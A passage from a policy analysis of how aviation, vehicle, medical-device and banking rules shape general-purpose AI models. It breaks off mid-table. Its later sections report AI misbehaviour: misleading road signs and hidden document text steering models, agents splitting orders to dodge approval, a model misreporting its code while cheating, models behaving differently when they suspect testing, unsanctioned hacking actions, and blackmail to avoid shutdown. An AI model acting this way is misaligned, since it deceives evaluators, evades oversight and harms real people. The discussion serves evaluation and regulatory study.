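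The airline can therefore choose how much evidence it needs. If the technician opens the approved manual, confirms the diagnosis and follows the printed procedure, the airline may be able to use the assistant without qualifying it. If the assistant decides that a fault can wait until next month and nobody checks, the airline has to qualify the assistant. That would require a fixed version of the model and good evidence of its error rate, and the airline might want the developer's help with both. Paying a technician to check will usually be cheaper than qualifying the assistant.

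A technician who reads the page that the assistant found can confirm that the page supports the advice, but not that the assistant found every relevant page. If the assistant overlooks an important service bulletin in one case out of 200, technicians who check only what it shows them will miss every one of those omissions. Full verification would mean searching the manuals again, which would remove much of the assistant's value. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much.

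Engineers may also use general-purpose models when they design an aircraft. The FAA's roadmap treats language models as possible tools for testing software and tracing requirements, and notes that they may produce made-up material. Companies remain responsible for their compliance documents however they produce them. An engineer can use a chatbot to draft a test plan for the runway detector, as long as the company verifies the plan and takes responsibility for it.

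### Safety cases for automated cars

Vehicle authorities have less say over how companies train their models. For automated driving, they increasingly rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company might claim that its car yields to pedestrians at crossings. It would break this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects people in the rain and brakes in time, and support each with simulations, track tests and driving records.

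The United Nations hosts the forum where most large car-producing countries agree on vehicle rules. In January 2026 one of the forum's working parties approved draft global rules for automated driving and sent them to the full forum for a vote scheduled for June. Under the draft, a manufacturer needs a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities it uses to find and control risks from design to retirement. In countries with type approval, the authority audits the management system, assesses the safety case and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer must also monitor its cars on the road and report safety problems. The EU has had similar requirements for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

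A safety case gives a company more freedom than learning assurance, because the company chooses the argument. A self-driving car company can also collect evidence faster than an aircraft maker. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, and crashes that cause only injuries are far more common. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven more than 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel. That is enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, but not enough to conclude much about deaths. A company with such a record has less need to explain what was in the training data.

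ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, is the car industry's closest equivalent to learning assurance. It covers safety requirements for the AI, data collection and checking, testing, and the final safety argument. It is voluntary, but carmakers can require it in their suppliers' contracts.

Carmakers and their suppliers already divide safety work in written agreements. An older standard, ISO 26262, also lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which car it will go into, if the supplier states its assumptions and the carmaker checks that they hold. Chipmakers often work this way. A model developer could similarly state the conditions under which it had tested a model's vision, but it would have to want automotive customers enough to do the work.

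The US federal government requires less before sale. It lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and has no performance standard written specifically for automated driving. Since 2021 NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance, and it can order recalls. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review companies' safety cases. A House bill introduced in early 2026 would make safety cases compulsory.

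| Rules | Main duty | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposals | Learning assurance, or qualification of unchecked tools | The company seeking approval, or the organisation using the tool |
| FAA policy | Evidence agreed for each project | The applicant |
| UN draft on automated driving | Safety management system, safety case, monitoring | The manufacturer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, data management and testing | Companies that adopt it or accept it in a contract |
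| US federal vehicle law | Self-certification, recalls, crash reports | The carmaker, and for crash reports also the driving system's developer or operator |

In the last row, "developer" means a company such as Waymo that makes the driving system. A company that trained a general-purpose model earlier in the supply chain has no duty under any of these rules, unless it also makes vehicles, aircraft equipment or driving systems.

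### Driving systems that began as general-purpose models

Despite the safety rules, general-purpose models have contributed a good deal to automated driving. In October 2024 Waymo's researchers published a paper on EMMA, an experimental driving model that started with the design and weights of a small version of Google's Gemini, including the general knowledge stored in those weights. The researchers then trained it on driving data to turn camera images and route instructions into a planned path. They reported that it could process only a few frames at a time, didn't use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power.

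In December 2025, Waymo described a system closer to its commercial one. One component is a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then fine-tuned it on its own driving data. It helps with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A faster component combines camera, laser and radar data. Waymo uses large models to train smaller ones that can run in the car, and a separate layer of software checks the path they generate.

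Nvidia built Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, on Cosmos-Reason, its family of models for reasoning about the physical world. It had made an earlier member of that family by further training one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. For Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia added a component that produces the car's path and trained the model on driving scenes paired with explanations of what the driver should do and why. It then used reinforcement learning to make the model's explanations match its driving more closely. On difficult scenes, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that predicted only the path. Nvidia offers it mainly as a teacher model for training smaller ones. The driving software Nvidia developed with Mercedes-Benz pairs a learned system with conventional safety software.

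The Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Tsinghua University took a similar approach with DriveVLM in 2024, starting from another Qwen model. They kept a conventional driving system alongside it because vision-language models were slow and poor at judging space.

These systems weaken the simplest version of the hypothesis. Safety rules have not kept general-purpose models out of driving entirely, since models derived from them now help control cars. But the companies adapted copies of Gemini and Qwen with driving data, new outputs and separate checks, and left the original models unchanged. They mostly cited speed, sensors and rare events as their reasons, rather than vehicle rules.

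The companies' silence about rules proves little, because engineers writing for other engineers rarely discuss type approval. Waymo is better evidence because it shares a parent company with Google, which develops Gemini, and so can ask for changes without relying on a supplier's goodwill or a sales contract. This makes it a likely place for vehicle rules to change a general-purpose model, if they do so anywhere. But Waymo's published work describes adapting Gemini to driving after Google had trained it. Google may have made changes for Waymo that neither company has announced, but it would have needed a strong reason, because retraining a copy is much cheaper than changing Gemini for everyone.

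US companies need no federal approval of their training data, yet they still retrain models for driving and shrink them to run in the car. This suggests that much of the preference for purpose-built models comes from engineering and would probably remain if regulators did nothing. Strict assurance requirements seem to explain the narrower fact that models derived from general-purpose ones already help to drive cars but have no settled route into an aircraft's most critical functions.

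A copy can keep the original model's faults as well as its knowledge. Vision-language models learn from the web to read text in images, and they often follow instructions in that text. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, showed in 2025 that misleading signs could make driving agents built on such models choose dangerous actions. A driving company can train against this or add a rule to ignore unofficial signs, but only if it suspects the problem, and neither fix would change the original model.

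General-purpose models can also help produce the evidence in a safety case. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce realistic camera and laser data for events its cars rarely encounter. Under the EU's rules for automated vehicles, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its simulator is credible. As with the maintenance assistant, the duty falls on the company that uses the tool.

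### Chat assistants in the same car

Carmakers use general-purpose models most directly in voice assistants. Volkswagen announced in January 2024 that its assistant would pass some questions to ChatGPT if its own system couldn't answer them. The company said ChatGPT would have no access to vehicle data. When Tesla introduced the chatbot Grok in 2025, it said Grok couldn't issue commands to the car. Drivers could ask about a town's history, for example, but older software still handled functions such as heating.

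This separation lets a carmaker use a model that it could never justify in a braking system. The developer also has almost nothing to change for safety reasons, because the carmaker's software decides what the assistant can control. Google does offer carmakers a version of its Gemini-based technology tuned for vehicles, which Mercedes-Benz was the first to adopt. But Google presented it as a better way to find restaurants and answer questions about the route, not as a response to vehicle rules.

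The separation is already weakening. By the end of 2025, Tesla let Grok set and edit navigation destinations. A wrong destination is mostly a nuisance, but an assistant that could switch on automated driving or override a speed setting would belong in the carmaker's safety case. The carmaker could then ask the developer for evidence about the model, or add a fixed rule that limits the assistant's access to those controls.

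## Behavioural guarantees: what regulators test and who makes the product pass

Like that carmaker, device makers and banks can either ask the developer for evidence or add a rule of their own when a regulator wants their product to behave in a certain way. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI describes in unusual detail what that behaviour might be for medical devices.

### How the risk grid works

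The amount of proof required would depend on both how independently a device's software acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four levels of independence. At the lowest level, the software gives information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for future heart disease. At the second, it directs an action, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts alone.

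Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat therefore ranks below software that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Software that only gives advice can also rank high. Innolitics lists the FDA's examples, which include advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain and how to adjust an insulin dose. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low.

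A company can't move its product down the grid by changing the label. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't help. It would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering whether the risk is greater when the user is a patient or a generalist rather than a specialist, since these users may be less able to spot a wrong answer.

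The triage assistant directs an action, and a mistake could kill someone, so it would rank high on the second axis. But the company couldn't work out from the grid how many cases to test. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify what evidence each region requires or how the regions correspond to the FDA's three device classes. The grid may feel familiar to device makers, since Lenz compares it to the probability and severity ratings in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices.

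### Ten elements, and what a device company can add

A generative device accepts too many inputs to test them all, so the FDA is considering benchmarks. The paper proposes ten elements, and a company would use those that fit its device. The first two columns of the table below follow Innolitics' account. The third shows what the triage company could add without the model developer's help.

| Element | What the tests would probe | What the company could add |
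|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Whether the device spots danger in time without raising too many alarms | Fixed rules for symptoms such as chest pain |
| Staying in scope | Whether users or hidden instructions can draw it away from its task, and whether it refuses too much | Filters on what goes in and comes out |
| Calibration | Whether it sounds sure about disputed or outdated information | Several runs of each case, with a doctor called if they disagree |
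| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | A search of approved guidelines |
| Information gathering | Whether it asks the right follow-up questions before settling on an answer | A checklist of required questions |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | An ordinary calculator with limits |
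| Communication | Plain language, empathy, and whether users come to trust it too much | Fixed wording for common messages |
| Robustness | Whether answers hold up when users repeat or rephrase a question, or talk for a long time | A fixed output format |
| Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy | A better speech model for accents |
| Agentic conduct | Whether it notices failed tools and asks a person before irreversible steps | Limited permissions and an approval button |

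The FDA would test the finished device rather than the model alone. Wilson Sonsini explains that prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails and the interface can all affect a device's performance, so the model's scores are unlikely to show that the device is competent. The company can therefore pass by improving its own software without changing the model.

Software around the model works less well when a test penalises errors in both directions. Hall Render describes the FDA's concern that too little escalation delays care, while too much leads to unnecessary treatment and anxiety. In an invented example, 60 emergency patients have chest pain and 10 of them are having a heart attack. The model alone marks 8 of the 10 as urgent, along with 12 of the other 50. Adding a fixed rule that marks all 60 as urgent catches every heart attack but raises the false alarms from 12 to 50. If the FDA allowed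 no missed heart attacks and at most 20 false alarms, the model would fail with or without the rule.

The company would then need a better way to separate the two groups. It could add heart tracing results to the rule, buy a specialised model, or move to a stronger general-purpose model. Only the last option gives a developer a reason to improve its general-purpose model, but even then the company would probably choose a model already on sale rather than ask for a new one.

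Consistent errors are also hard to fix from outside the model. If the model always underrates pain in elderly patients, ten runs will give the same wrong answer. A rule that raises the urgency level for everyone over 80 would catch the missed cases but cause more false alarms.

After the benchmarks, the company would have to confirm that the device works in practice. The five methods in the paper range from running the device on past patients' data to a prospective clinical study. In one, called shadow deployment, the device runs in a working hospital but staff don't see its output. Lenz thinks that these methods are reasonable and that device makers have used them before. All five test the finished device, so the developer would only have to supply a working model.

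### UpDoc: a language model around a dose calculator

UpDoc is an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, and the company behind it describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The clearance letter and the summary published with it show how the work is divided:

1. A doctor sets the treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the method of adjustment.
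2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, or by talking to a component called the UpDoc Agent.
3. The company's cloud software calculates the next dose from the doctor's plan.
4. The patient receives the instruction through the app, which can also deliver it in conversation.

The app doesn't interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A single adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20% unless the doctor chooses otherwise.

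UpDoc did no clinical testing for the submission. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company provided usability studies and software documentation. FDA compared the app with d-Nav, an older dose calculator that patients operate with a keypad. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose".

None of these documents mentions a language model. That detail comes from the company and press reports. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that reports from 2024 named GPT-4 and Google's MedLM among the models UpDoc used. When the company announced its clearance in June 2026, Innolitics wasn't certain that the announcement referred to the December decision, though Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* treats the two as the same clearance. Steptoe also says that a locked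 algorithm handles dosing while the language model handles the conversation.

The model can still do harm by passing on the wrong facts. Suppose the target range is 80 to 130, and the model records a reading of 115 as 150. The protocol may then raise a dose that was already right. On a dose of 20 units, the default limit keeps the first increase to 4 units, but three such mistakes in a row would bring the dose to about 35, even with the calculator working correctly each time. A missed symptom could be worse, because the app locks only if the symptom is recorded. UpDoc could reduce both risks by having the app read each value back to the patient, which again requires nothing from the model developer.

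The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, all of which must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan allows new languages and new ways of entering data, but none of its categories mentions replacing one language model with another. If the model's developer retired it, UpDoc would have to decide whether the replacement fitted the plan or needed a new submission.

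The FDA may have learned more from the confidential submission, but the public record doesn't include the model's name, its version or how often it gets a spoken number wrong. Thin evidence is common among AI devices. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) cites a study of 691 of them in which only 1.6% reported data from randomised trials. The same report quotes Cleveland Clinic's digital chief, who said the clearance "was an important factor" in the decision to try UpDoc. The clearance has commercial value, but most of it goes to the company that built the safeguards around the model.

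Other device makers have good reason to copy this design. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) suggests that the agency is moving towards narrow products with preset clinical limits. Innolitics lists "triage without fixed escalation criteria" among the products that would be harder to clear this way, so the triage company would benefit from writing such criteria and leaving the conversation to the model.

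Lenders can divide the work in a similar way. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. If a language model made the decision, the lender would struggle to show that the reasons the model generated had determined the decision. The lender can avoid this problem by using an ordinary scorecard to decide and the language model to draft the letter.

### Developers have improved health answers for everyone

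Developers have put a lot of work into their models' medical behaviour. OpenAI worked with doctors from 60 countries on HealthBench, its test of health conversations. The Decoder reports that the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, and that GPT-4.1 marks the answers against some 48,000 criteria. OpenAI later published HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3, a model trained to reason before it answers.

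In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests tasks that clinicians do. About a third of the examples come from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes these results:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 64.7 |

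Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the professional version of HealthBench, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI considers the original HealthBench close to the limit of what it can measure in leading models and recommends the professional version.

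The software around the model also affects scores on this test. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's workspace for doctors. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The workspace added about 11 points, while the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 4.2. These gains aren't strictly comparable because they start from different levels, but a device company could more easily imitate the workspace than the model upgrade.

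OpenAI has also improved its free model's health answers. OpenAI's *提升 ChatGPT 的健康智能* (2026), the Chinese version of a June post, describes GPT-5.5 Instant as better at recognising emergencies, asking for context and explaining uncertainty. Doctors review sample answers, describe the ideal response and identify failures. They have reviewed more than 700,000 answers, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Health Intelligence for Free Users*. Search Engine Journal reports that the share of health answers OpenAI's monitors flagged for possible factual problems fell by 71% in two months.

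Demand is a better explanation for this than a sector rule, since more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to the June post. If a sector rule had caused it, it would be spillover in the strongest sense. The qualities OpenAI measures overlap with the FDA's elements, especially escalation and communication, but both lists reflect what doctors consider good practice.

The FDA was also loosening its rules while this work was under way. STAT's opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) describes how the agency relaxed its policy on decision-support tools in January 2026, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. If strict device rules had been driving the training, it should have slowed after that, but the scores kept rising. Regulation could still have encouraged this training in another way, because looser rules let companies sell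 more medical products, which makes a model with good medical skills more valuable.

A new version of a model can score lower on a health benchmark than the version it replaces. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 on HealthBench Professional and its successor, Fable 5.1, at 56.6. One benchmark isn't enough to establish that the newer model is worse for patients, but a developer that had guaranteed medical performance to its customers would have had to consider the drop carefully before releasing the model as an upgrade.

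### Asking before acting, and reading company accounts

For one of the FDA's elements, training did more than surrounding software. OpenAI used deliberately difficult tasks in simulated workplaces to test whether its models would take harmful or unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 18.8% of tests. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to take care over consequential actions, took them in 3.4% of tests without the policy and 3.0% with it.

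A hospital would want this behaviour from an agent that orders drugs, and a bank would want it from one that pays invoices. But the tests used email, project management and sales software, which companies in every industry have. OpenAI had plenty of reason to train for this without a sector regulator, since any customer would be annoyed by an unauthorised purchase. A regulator may find it easiest to get what it wants from a general-purpose model when the developer already has such a reason, but the regulator then has little to do with the result.

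In finance, developers have focused on analysts' work. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.3% on Finance Agent, a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, up from 44.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The test's questions resemble those a junior analyst might answer from company filings. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models.

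These efforts probably make a model better at drafting credit memos. They don't address what a bank's validators find hardest to check, such as whether a memo omits the most important risk. Banks pay for faster analysis, which is enough to explain the training.

### Products for hospitals and banks

Sector rules have had a clearer effect on how developers handle data. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations in the product, which is open to verified US clinicians, and that clinicians who handle protected patient data can sign a Business Associate Agreement. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a hospital to have such an agreement with a supplier that handles patient data on its behalf.

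The evidence that the rule led to the agreement is unusually good, because the agreement takes its name and much of its content from the rule, and only customers with patient data need one. This is a middle-strength spillover, since OpenAI has changed its terms and data handling but not the model.

The pattern in finance is less clear. When Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025, it connected its models to market data and linked their answers to sources. A bank's validators would welcome the links, but so would an analyst who has to defend a number to a client.

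Developers that sell these workspaces are also starting to write the surrounding software themselves. If OpenAI sold a version of its clinical workspace for diagnosing individual patients, it could become a device maker directly bound by the FDA's rules. The relaxed policy of January 2026 makes this less likely. Under that policy, STAT predicts, many tools that suggest diagnoses will reach clinics without FDA review.

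### What developers promise in writing

Developers' standard terms give a device company very little contractual guarantee that a model will perform as well as it did in tests. OpenAI has promised in its business terms that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, but it disclaims fitness for a particular purpose and doesn't guarantee accurate output. Anthropic also disclaims accuracy in its commercial terms and tells customers to check factual statements themselves. Both companies generally limit their liability to a customer to about a year's fees.

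The promise to match the documentation could discourage developers from including useful facts in it. If a developer wrote that its model misses no more than one case of sepsis in 100, a customer could treat the sentence as a warranty, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving it out. The device company, which the promise is meant to protect, might then not get that information.

Some invented figures show why developers don't offer more. Suppose a developer guarantees that the model will underrate at most one emergency patient in 1,000, and an update raises that to two in 1,000. Hospitals use the triage assistant for 2 million patients a year, so the update causes 2,000 extra errors a year. If one in 100 of those leads to a claim of $500,000, the claims come to $10 million. A device company that pays the developer $1 million a year could recover at most $1 million under the usual limit.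 To cover the rest, the developer would have to charge many times its normal price.

The developer can also fairly object to any such guarantee, because it doesn't control the prompt, the microphone or the nurse's training. It could more easily promise that a dated version of the model will reach a certain score on an agreed set of cases, since it could check that before signing. But the device company would then learn only how the model performs on those cases.

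Developers accept legal risk when enough customers want them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both agree to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over the models' output. Customers in every industry worry about copyright, and a developer that refused would stand out among its rivals. Far fewer customers need a guarantee about how a model handles a specific medical condition such as sepsis.

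Usage policies put duties on the customer instead. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and the automation of high-stakes medical, credit or insurance decisions without human review. The human-review rule is looser than OpenAI's old GPT-3 rule on credit decisions. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review health and financial advice before it reaches consumers. Anthropic clarified in September 2025 that this requirement doesn't cover dealings between businesses, so it wouldn't apply to a bank's internal credit memos.

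Medical licensing and lending law probably influenced these lists, but the conditions developers took from those laws apply to their customers. A triage company that follows OpenAI's policy has to keep a nurse or doctor involved, and it gets no assurance about the model in return. The FDA doesn't check whether a device maker has a better contract than this. Its clearance letter to UpDoc includes the standard notice that its device centre "does not evaluate information related to contract liability warranties".

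## Alignment-relevant properties that the pressure does and does not reach

Even if a developer guaranteed a score on sepsis cases, the guarantee would cover only the model's behavior in one product, whereas alignment-relevant traits can affect its behavior wherever it is used. The table compares nine of these traits with the closest thing that medical, financial, vehicle or aviation authorities ask for.

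| Trait of the model | Closest demand from a sector regulator | What the demand leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The product doesn't sound surer than it should | Overconfidence in every other product |
| Staying within scope | The product sticks to its task | Whether the model respects limits that no filter enforces |
| Resisting manipulated inputs | Hidden instructions don't change the output | Attacks that work only in other products |
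| Pausing for human approval | A person confirms irreversible steps | Whether the model looks for a way around the person |
| Honesty towards evaluators | The company reports its test results accurately | Whether the model reports its own work accurately |
| Pursuing the intended goal rather than reward | Good results on the intended task | Why the model gets good results |
| Behaving the same when tested | Tests resemble real use | Whether the model recognises them anyway |
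| Dangerous capabilities outside the sector | None | Skill at breaking into computers, for example |
| Conduct before release | None | What the model does inside the developer's own company |

Sector rules have some effect on calibration, scope, the handling of manipulated inputs and human approval, because faults in these tend to show up in the finished product. They have little effect on the other five properties.

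### Faults that show up in the product

When a well-calibrated model reports 90% confidence, its answers are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the triage company finds that its model is right only 70% of the time at that level. The company can have its software display 70% whenever the model reports 90%. Nurses then see accurate figures and the device passes review, but a student who asks the same model about a headache still gets the inflated figure.

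Filters also leave the model itself unchanged. A bank can strip white text out of borrowers' documents so that instructions hidden there never reach the model. But the model is as likely as before to obey instructions it finds in a document, and another company may use it to read email without a filter.

Software can enforce human approval more completely than the other three. If a hospital's ordering system won't send a prescription until a doctor clicks a button, the agent can't skip the doctor, however its developer trained it. But the agent might split a large order into several that fall below the approval limit, or describe the order so blandly that the doctor clicks without reading. An inspector who confirms that the button works will learn little about whether the model would try to avoid it.

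These are also the traits that give developers a commercial reason to retrain the model itself. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be careful with consequential actions, a trait that customers in every industry want.

### Why the other traits stay out of view

Most sector law regulates a product according to its intended use. The model inside a triage assistant may be very good at breaking into computer networks, but ranking patients doesn't involve that, so the FDA has no reason to ask about it. The FDA might care more about whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, since that is a health matter. But no device company would list that as an intended use, and a test of the finished assistant would probably not check for it.

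Sector regulators also test the product rather than the model, which makes it hard to see why a model does well. A bank's agent for closing fraud alerts could get the same score on the bank's test files whether it had learned what fraud looks like or only which explanations reviewers accept. The difference would matter if a new kind of fraud came with a plausible explanation.

A model's account of its own work can mislead a tester too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that tempted it to cheat. An automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating. Peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's descriptions sounded fine, but the model had misreported the numbers in its code. This was a couple of days' work by one person, but a validator who reads a model's explanation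 and skips its code could easily make the same mistake.

Tests before approval mostly measure typical performance and can miss rare faults. A serious fault that appears in one conversation out of 100,000 would occur about 20 times a year in hospitals that use the assistant for 2 million patients. Monitoring after sale could find these cases, but only if someone realised that events in different hospitals had the same cause. Aviation authorities address this problem best, by demanding evidence of how a company built the system. That demand has so far kept general-purpose models out of critical functions.

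The last reason is that sector rules start to apply only when someone offers a product for sale or a supervised firm decides to use one. By then, the developer may have been using the model internally for months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

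In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, goes further. It argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents because they arose much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to work within AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain from this arrangement, but its point about timing holds regardless, and it applies to device companies, which can't test a model before they know it exists.

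### Isn't a reliable product enough?

A medical regulator could reply that most of this is outside its remit. Patients need an assistant that spots heart attacks. If it does so year after year, it doesn't matter to them whether the underlying model is trying to find the truth or to please an imagined grader. The FDA also employs doctors and engineers who know how to judge a device, but it has less expertise in the motives of language models.

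This reply is nearly right for some products. UpDoc's insulin app calculates doses with fixed logic, so its language model can do only limited harm whatever its inclinations. The reply gets weaker as the model does more, because the regulator must then judge the product's reliability solely from tests of the model's behaviour, and evaluation awareness affects the results of those tests.

Models have become good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best about 89% (guessing would give 50%). In each closed-model family, the newest model did best. The benchmark measures whether models can tell the difference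 when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted.

Some models clearly do consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. It is less clear how much this changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of the model, which looked for signs of awareness in its internal activity. Anthropic linked the awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company says little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse.

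Other researchers have tried to measure the effect, and their results conflict:

- *Little effect.* *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested.
- *Better behaviour in tests.* peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%.
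- *Worse behaviour in tests.* Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and naming the wrong purpose made it do worse.

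*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found mixed evidence on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of those in which it didn't. But the study found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

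A model can also become dangerous because it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often used bad reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks nothing is real.

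A regulator can't mark down every test score by a standard amount, because the error may go in either direction. The error could also be large. Suppose the triage model misses 1% of emergencies among cases it classifies as likely tests and 4% among the rest. In a trial based on tidy published cases, it classifies 90% as likely tests, so it misses 1.3% of emergencies. In hospitals, it classifies 5% as likely tests and misses 3.85% of emergencies, about three times the trial rate.

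Shadow deployment, the silent hospital trial in the FDA's paper, is a good partial remedy for device makers and needs no access to the model's internals. The model receives the same text as in ordinary use, so the input contains few clues that it is being tested. The method suits products that handle one narrow task thousands of times a day, so a triage company may be better placed in this respect than AISI, which has to invent the dilemmas it uses in its tests.

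Few studies of medical AI come close to this. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) cites a review of 519 studies, of which only 5% used data from real patient care. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes a systematic gap between models' results on benchmarks and in practice. It attributes the gap to unstated assumptions, such as that patients will type one clear question with all the facts in it. That explanation doesn't require evaluation awareness, but a regulator who saw such a gap would struggle to tell whether evaluation awareness or unstated assumptions had caused it.

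The remedy also works badly for rare and serious events. A hospital can't wait for a real mistake to find out whether its drug-ordering agent would hide one from a doctor, so somebody has to stage it, and models are good at spotting staged events. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The FDA's elements and the banks' validation guidance contain no equivalent step, so an assessor who follows them could finish without noticing a problem.

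A regulator who cares only about reliable products therefore still has a reason to care about this trait, at least for agents. Without studying models' motives, the FDA could ask for trials on live cases where possible and, where they aren't, ask developers how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Developers already measure this, so they could answer from existing documentation.

### Would training for one sector improve the whole model?

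Sector rules could improve traits that no sector regulator mentioned. If a developer trained its model to be honest with doctors, for example, the model might become more honest with everyone, including people who test it.

The most relevant experiment comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They measured misbehaviour in three such tests and compared several kinds of extra training:

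| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
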